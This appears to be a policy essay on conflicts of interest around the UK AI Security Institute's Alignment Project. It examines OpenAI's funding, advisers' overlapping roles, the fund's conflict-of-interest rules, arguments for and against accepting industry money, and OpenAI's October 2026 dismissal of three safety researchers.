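A study of people or products involves many choices that can favour a sponsor, including how certain a result must be before it counts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare two studies of Meta's platforms. An internal study of benefits to users' well-being accepted results with up to a 10% probability of arising by chance if there was no real effect. In a later study with academics, people who left the platform voted for Donald Trump slightly less often. That probability was 7.6% for this result, after a correction for testing many outcomes, and the team judged it not significant. The stricter rule was reasonable, but under the looser one Meta's platform would have appeared to change votes.

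Anyone with the right training can check a mathematical proof, whoever paid for it, and software can check it too if it is written in a formal language. It would therefore be very hard for OpenAI to use its funding to get a false theorem accepted for long. By a rough count, four or five of the 11 Alignment Project grants with public descriptions are mainly mathematical, so this safeguard covers a good part of the fund's work.

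Even when a proof is correct, funding could influence which theorem researchers choose to prove and how they explain what it means. A proof that honesty wins in AI debate may hold only for certain kinds of argument, and a careless summary could omit that condition. Cochrane similarly found that the conclusions of company-sponsored studies matched their results less well than those of other studies. A researcher might also quietly drop a project that was about to prove that a popular safety method can't work.

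Mathematicians have raised the question of who chooses the problems. In October 2026, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence warned that companies which appoint researchers to interpret AI results could reduce mathematicians' control over their own field and shift it towards company priorities. *Exploring Collaborative Debating Models for the future of science* similarly notes that a company can decide what other people spend their time on by publishing a large body of results, even if all the results are correct.

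Experimental projects have less protection than mathematical ones. But the September 2026 study of alignment midtraining, which credited the fund, found that a small number of conflicting examples could undo much of the method's effect. Researchers at Anthropic, one of the fund's backers, had reported better results for the same method. It is encouraging that these grantees evidently felt free to publish bad news, though a single paper can't prove that grantees in general do.

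### Overlapping roles

AISI tests OpenAI's models and belongs to a government that uses the company's products. Nine days before the fund opened, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed an agreement with the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (OpenAI, 2025). Its non-binding commitments include wider use of AI in government, a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI, and possible joint research on security. OpenAI's technology already supported parts of Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants, and a government chatbot that answers questions from small businesses.

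AISI therefore has reasons to stay on good terms with a company whose products it is supposed to examine critically. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that organisations that monitor frontier labs should get their money from sources fully independent of those labs. It accepts that these organisations need access to the labs' models and computing power, but argues that this access should come only under explicit agreements that protect the organisations' priorities and publication decisions.

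The Alignment Project doesn't monitor OpenAI, so the argument applies more to AISI than to the fund. OpenAI's £5.6 million is for outside research projects, while AISI gets its own budget from the British government. Losing the money would disappoint AISI but would not stop it from testing models. Losing access to OpenAI's models would do more damage, and that risk existed before the grant. There is no evidence that AISI has softened an assessment to protect either the money or its access.

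Two of the fund's advisers also have overlapping roles. The first is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI (2024) announced that he joined its board in August 2024. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation confirmed that he chairs its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across all of OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that the committee had four members in late 2025 and could block the release of a model it considered unsafe.

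Kolter helps to govern OpenAI, one of the fund's donors, while advising on the fund's direction. His role at OpenAI is to restrain the company when necessary, so his interests are not the same as those of someone who sells its products. He is also an expert on making AI systems robust, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had good reason to want his advice. AISI lists him on the fund's home page only as a professor and head of department. The page does give a company role for another adviser, Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind, although it marks that entry "TBC".

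The other is Yoshua Bengio, whose nonprofit, LawZero, won a grant. His entry also gives only his academic positions. He was already on the advisory board when the UK government launched the fund, before anyone could apply. An adviser who encourages the fund to prioritise one kind of research can help a project of that kind without seeing its application. LawZero might well have won anyway, because it has a well-developed proposal from one of the best-known researchers in the field. Nothing public suggests that Bengio or Kolter acted improperly.

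AISI's published rule on conflicts of interest is a single sentence that doesn't define a conflict or specify what happens when there is one. The rule is also about assessing applications, so it may not cover advisers. AISI may have more detailed internal rules.

ARIA (2024), one of the fund's other backers, has a much clearer rule for its own programmes. Its programme directors must withdraw from any decision that involves a real or perceived conflict of interest. They can't see the proposal, and a different director leads the assessment. When Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board while still advising the US government on AI, the announcement ended with a note that he would withdraw from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his government job. AISI could quickly publish a similar note about Kolter and Bengio.

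### Should a public fund take company money?

Abdalla and Abdalla favour sequestration, the medical ethicists' term for ending or severely limiting financial relationships between an industry and the people who study it. In their view, readers learn from disclosure only that a problem exists. Bak-Coleman and colleagues oppose such a complete separation. They point out that working with companies can give academics data they could not otherwise get, and can turn academic ideas into products and policies. They prefer stricter disclosure, independent ethical review and more public money.

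Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud provider Civo, made a different criticism when OpenAI and Microsoft joined the fund. He welcomed the initiative, but told Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) that safety also depends on where data is stored and who owns the infrastructure, and warned against making British AI "overly dependent on foreign-owned tech giants". Civo competes with Amazon and Microsoft, so Boost has a commercial interest in this argument. It applies better to Amazon's computing credits than to OpenAI's money, which researchers can spend with any supplier. But he is right that a country can become dependent on companies through many small arrangements that each look harmless.

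A pooled fund run by a public body is a reasonable compromise. The public body chooses the projects, so no company can reward a favourite researcher. Several companies backing the Alignment Project are competitors, so OpenAI would gain little from suppressing a result that embarrassed Anthropic. OpenAI also provides only about a fifth of the money, so the fund could survive without it. The main weakness is that competitors can share an interest, such as avoiding strict regulation, and pooling their money would not correct that. A government that wants AI investment may also not be eager to fund research that discourages it.

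Refusing OpenAI's money would have made the fund more independent, but it would have supported about 12 fewer projects of average size. A compulsory levy on AI companies could raise the same amount without anyone having to please a donor, but it would need legislation. Until then, accepting the money and publishing the terms seems better than refusing it. AISI has accepted the money but has not published the terms.

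### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI's treatment of its own staff gives some evidence of how it deals with outside scrutiny. On 9 October 2026, it announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

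The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with the evaluator METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

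Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator. Outsiders can't tell what happened without the investigation's findings. The case is most relevant to organisations like METR, which need OpenAI's staff to speak frankly to them. The Alignment Project's grantees don't work for OpenAI or handle its secrets, so the company could not punish them in this way.
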